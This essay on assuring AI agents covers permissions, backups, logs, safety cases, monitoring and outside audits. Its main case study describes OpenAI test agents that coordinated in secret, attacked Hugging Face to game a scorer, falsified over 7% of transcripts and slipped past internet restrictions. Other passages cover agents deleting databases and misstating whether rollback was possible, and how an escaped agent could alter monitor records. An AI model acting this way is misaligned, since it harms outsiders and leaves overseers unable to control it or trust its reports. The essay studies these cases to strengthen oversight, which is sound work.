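If people catch few dangerous commands, a company needs controls that don't depend on someone reading each one.

Least privilege would have limited the damage at both AWS and PocketOS. The agent should have its own login with narrow permissions instead of borrowing an engineer's. An assurer would ask for a list of what the login can do, taken from the live system rather than a policy document. They would also try some forbidden actions and check that the system blocks them.

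Separate test and live systems let an agent make mistakes on copies. PocketOS thought it had this separation, but a deletion in one system could reach the other. Different names and logins are not enough if both systems share storage. The best evidence of separation would be a rehearsal in which someone confirms that the live system has a good backup, deletes the whole test system, and shows that the live one keeps working.

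In a staged release, a change reaches a small group first and spreads only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an agent changes the settings of 10,000 customer accounts, starting with 100. If the change breaks every account it reaches, the company can stop after the first 100. But if it breaks only one account in 500, there is an 82% chance that none of the first 100 will be affected. A second group of 1,000 accounts before the full release would have an 86% chance of including at least one broken account. An assurer would ask why the company chose each group size and waiting time, and would ask for an example of a bad change that the process stopped automatically.

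An agent can delete a single database in one step, so staged release doesn't protect it. To recover from a deletion, the company needs backups that the agent's login can't access. Daily backups would limit the loss to about a day of data, compared with the three months that PocketOS had to rebuild. A company can't be sure a backup works until someone has restored it, so an assurer would want to know the date of the last full restoration, how long it took and how much data was missing. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. It did work, but he had no earlier test result to check the agent's statement against.

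Human approval works best if the company saves it for irreversible steps. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and 0.8% are irreversible, its user would get eight prompts instead of 1,000 and could spend several minutes on each. But it is hard to decide which steps qualify. The agent at PocketOS treated its deletion as a change to a test system, so a rule that relied on the agent's judgement might not have triggered a prompt. The cloud host could instead require confirmation every time a storage volume is deleted. An assurer would check who drew up the list of steps that need approval, look for ways around it, and mix some requests known to be dangerous in with real ones to see how many the approvers reject.

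Complete logs let a company work out what happened. Each entry should record the command, the login, any approval, the result, and the versions of the model and prompt. The agent must not be able to edit the log. An assurer could pick a live change at random and trace it back to the person who requested it. They could also pick an approved request and check that the agent did only what the person approved.

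Logs matter partly because an agent's own explanation isn't a reliable record. After the deletion at Replit, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". The PocketOS agent wrote a longer explanation about guessing and breaking its rules. A language model can write a plausible account of a failure whether or not it matches the cause. The Replit agent had already been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

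### Why test results go stale

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, tools, permissions and surrounding systems. Changing any of these can make the result out of date.

Suppose a company tests an agent with ten tools. There are 1,000 possible sequences of three tool uses, counting repeats. Adding an eleventh tool raises the number to 1,331, including 331 that the old tests can't have covered. Most of these will be harmless, but some won't be. For example, an agent that can read customer records is fairly safe if it can't send anything outside the company. Connecting it to email makes it much less safe, and testing the email tool alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

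Changing an agent's prompt can matter as much as changing its tools. If a manager adds "finish the task without asking questions" to an agent's instructions, the agent may stop asking before it deletes something. The company might not think of this as a software change, since nobody edited the code.

Strengthening an automated check can also introduce new failures. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. In a second test on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the check caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The change was good overall, but a company mainly worried about one of the attacks in that 2% would have become less safe, and its old test result would not have shown this.

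Results can also become outdated quickly. In the same article, Anthropic compared how its agent and OpenAI's handled hidden malicious instructions, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the comparison on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its automated check, which Anthropic acknowledged could change the results.

An agent's test results can become outdated even if the agent doesn't change. The AI tool in Amazon's March incident drew its advice from an outdated wiki. A test of that tool could have been accurate when the wiki was current and misleading later.

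A company can limit the work by keeping a fixed set of tests, including one for each past incident, and running them after every change. A new tool that can alter live systems should trigger a fuller review. The company also has to know which version it was using. In a study by He and colleagues, the usage records didn't show which model a developer was using, so the researchers couldn't tell when anyone switched to each of three new models. An assurer investigating an outage with records like these would have the same problem.

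Controls outside the agent keep working when the model changes. If a database blocks deletions from the agent's login, it will block them from next month's model too. The company has to retest the control when someone changes the database or the permissions, but not every time a supplier updates the model. This is a practical reason to follow Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to trust simple guards instead of the model.

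### How many companies test their controls

Good independent figures on how many developers run coding agents are hard to find. The surveys that He and colleagues cite measure how many developers use AI of any kind. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that over 70% of developers used AI daily in 2026. Google's 2025 survey put adoption at 90%, but Google sells AI coding tools, so that figure is not independent. A developer who only asks a chatbot for help with a formula could count as an AI user in either survey.

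A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and others, which Anthropic cites, found that the agents companies had deployed tended to be simple and supervised by people. That is encouraging, but the survey doesn't show how well the supervision works.

Anthropic's data from Claude Code are better evidence of what companies and developers do, though they cover only one vendor's product. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Some of those sessions may run on isolated test machines, where skipping prompts would be reasonable, but others may have access to live systems. Another count of AI users would be less informative than a survey asking companies when they last restored a live system from backup and whether anyone has tried to make their agents exceed their permissions.

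## AI laboratories' own agents under test

AI laboratories run agents in training and in tests long before customers can use them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that required assurance only before public release would not have covered it.

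### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company tested the models with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, to measure what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution.

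The nonprofits METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three people to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

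In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

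| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads security staff to an ExploitGym run; the on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI finds signs of a serious compromise and revokes the agents' credentials |
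| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate; it connects its agents to the intrusion and says so publicly |

Knight Capital's staff generally didn't read their warning emails, but OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert and let the test continue. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen some of it in May.

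OpenAI concluded that four kinds of behaviour had combined: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It also found that it had not run its monitoring software, which reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the incident is a weak test of the current version.

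Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so they could trick it. The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got the answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) lists other questions that were out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but METR and Redwood did not check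 the claim about monitoring, which matters a great deal for preventing another incident.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and traced them to misconfigured tests dating back to April. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions another case involving an Australian government website.

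### Checks tied to release

Until last summer, outside checks on AI models mostly came shortly before release. An executive order President Trump signed in June asked for access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Neither period would have helped with a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had a similar gap, since it covered externally deployed models but only some internal ones.

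Tests before release are still useful. In September they led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. Those tests protected customers but could not protect Hugging Face, because it was exposed to OpenAI's agents as soon as the agents could reach the internet.

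*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development. But a training run is harder to assure than a finished product, because the reviewer has to judge a model that is still changing. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents rose during a training run that contributed to the prototype, so a reviewer who approved the model at the start of that run would have approved one that communicated this way less often.

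### Hundreds of agents at once

The agents could do more together than separately, which a test of one agent at a time would have missed. An agent that found something useful could post it for the others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the results alone.

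Using many agents also weakens the protection that a model's good behaviour provides. Some agents read the message board, recognised the activity as unethical and declined to take part. But even if 99% of agents refused, about 12 out of 1,200 would still go ahead, and each could recruit others. In the actual incident, more than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

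The volume of material also made the investigation difficult. Spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would take one person about 194 hours. The three investigators had six days on site, or about 144 hours in total if they worked eight-hour days, and they also had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged were less reliable than human researchers.

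Some transcripts were also unreliable. In more than 7% of them, agents had made the record show something other than what a command had done. All the cases found were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people.

### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let this work resume in stages under stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding results that score well.) OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold, and its *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the restart date.

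The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The attack developed over days, so a pause within an hour of detection would have been fast enough to interrupt it.

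A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training got through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. By then, OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its controls. The agent did far less damage this time, but the gap shows why new controls need testing before anyone relies on them.

On 18 November OpenAI said it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes cutting the whole computing cluster off from the internet and having the company's strongest models continually try to get out. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers.

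Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. The company said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch.

### A safety case for one test

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the paper calls "an aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as addressing whether a system is safe enough to deploy, but OpenAI wants to use one earlier, before the system is finished.

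Suppose a laboratory wants to run 2,000 agents for a week on security puzzles inside a closed network. A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "no agent in this run will affect a computer outside the network". The laboratory then gives its arguments for the claim, the evidence for each argument, and the assumptions that the evidence depends on.

| Argument | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
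| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents can't get out of the network | Testers tried 300 times and never succeeded | The agents are no more capable than the testers, and don't help one another |
| If one gets out, staff will stop the run within an hour | The monitor caught 95 of 100 planted examples; staff met the deadline in every drill | The monitor covers every agent, its records are accurate, and the staff on duty will stop the run |
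| An agent can't do serious harm in an hour | The network holds no passwords that work elsewhere | The agent won't find working passwords somewhere else |

The Hugging Face incident violated an assumption in every row of the table. The agents cooperated, the monitor wasn't running on the test, the on-call staff didn't stop an earlier run, and the agents found other people's credentials exposed on the internet.

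The evidence in the first row is also weaker than it looks. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If each of the 2,000 agents tries once, as many as 20 could escape. The monitor misses one in 20, so one escape could go undetected during the week. Showing through testing alone that the chance of any escape is below 5% would take about 120,000 attempts, all of them failures.

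The laboratory could run 200 agents instead of 2,000, which would cut the expected number of escapes by 90%. It could also physically disconnect the network, which would give it a reason beyond the test record to expect no escape. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a reason far more valuable than a longer test record. The laboratory would then be assuming that nobody has left a connection in place, which an outsider can check more easily than the limits of a model's ability.

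These calculations treat the defences as independent. If an escaped agent can also alter the records the monitor reads, the monitor may miss all 20 escapes. A good safety case therefore has to explain why one fault couldn't defeat several defences.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI wants people to review such a case:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
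- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

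The dissent report is the most promising of these, because it gives someone the job of finding assumptions like those in the table. But the author and the senior reviewers all work for OpenAI, and a delay costs their employer money. Whether a safety case provides assurance therefore depends largely on who the auditors are and what access they have.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

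| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, a research laboratory | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
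| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Models' behaviour during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The first assessment in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts six weeks.

These assessments look at training and internal use, which is when the Hugging Face incident happened. But the prototype behind most of that incident was an internal model, so Transluce's current terms would prevent it from publishing its findings about a similar model.

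Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of the work, including, in many cases, who joins the assessors' teams. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased with the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. He also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious omission, because even if OpenAI had an excellent rule about stopping dangerous runs, the public would have only the company's word that staff obey it.

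Apollo's terms show how an assessor can keep some independence without full access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

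Anthropic's approach has also drawn questions. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether it will create meaningful oversight.

### Agreements and laws

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a company that gave its auditor very little access would face embarrassment more than punishment.

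California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. The main events at OpenAI, from the first message between agents to the public disclosure, took about ten weeks, so all of them could have fallen between two audits.

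*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Congress could still override such laws. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. On his reading, it would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. That provision would remove the legal basis for the Illinois audits, though Wiblin is a critic of the bill and the draft could change.

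The term "audit" covers reviews of varying thoroughness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The METR and Redwood investigation, which had a narrow scope and six days on site, would probably sit near the bottom of the scale. A law or accord that required a specific level would be much harder to satisfy with a brief visit.

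### Whether auditors can do the job

Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as writing that there is a lack of "good approaches for understanding/overseeing" groups of agents, and that the AI tools used for the analysis were often wrong or overconfident. Sceptics can argue that if the best available investigators can't be sure what 1,200 agents did, a certificate from a less capable auditor could give false assurance.

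An auditor can do many useful checks without understanding the model. They can check whether the monitor covers every run, whether staff on duty can stop a run, and how long they take to stop one in a drill. Checking the monitor's coverage at OpenAI in June would have revealed the gap. Finding out why a model misbehaved takes longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower ones could provide basic facts sooner.

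Auditors can't make up for missing access with better methods. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* at the online forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. If companies wouldn't agree, the commenter suggested requiring this by law for severe incidents. A legal requirement seems right for incidents that harm outsiders, since Hugging Face had no say in what METR and Redwood could examine.

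### Whether companies can buy a good result

A company that pays its auditor can hire a different one after a bad report. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But they still needed OpenAI to give them access, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

An assessor also has a conflict of interest if it might one day sell itself to the company it assesses, and readers should know about it. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is evidence of independence, but it doesn't rule out a later sale. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A stronger remedy would be for all the laboratories to pay into a common fund and for a regulator to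 choose the auditor and set the scope of the audit. The industry would still pay the auditor, but no single company could dismiss it.

### What delay costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also says that the pauses and new controls substantially delayed its research. Some of the delayed work was about safety, because a laboratory has to run tests to learn what its models can do, so OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new, more secure systems first.

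A company that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful competitor, which would leave the public no safer. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared standards partly for this reason. Under their proposal, InfoCom reports, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed a set level of capability. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

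Shared standards would answer the objection about competition only if companies could trust each other's measurements. OpenAI suggests basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published figures for its own models. The figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.
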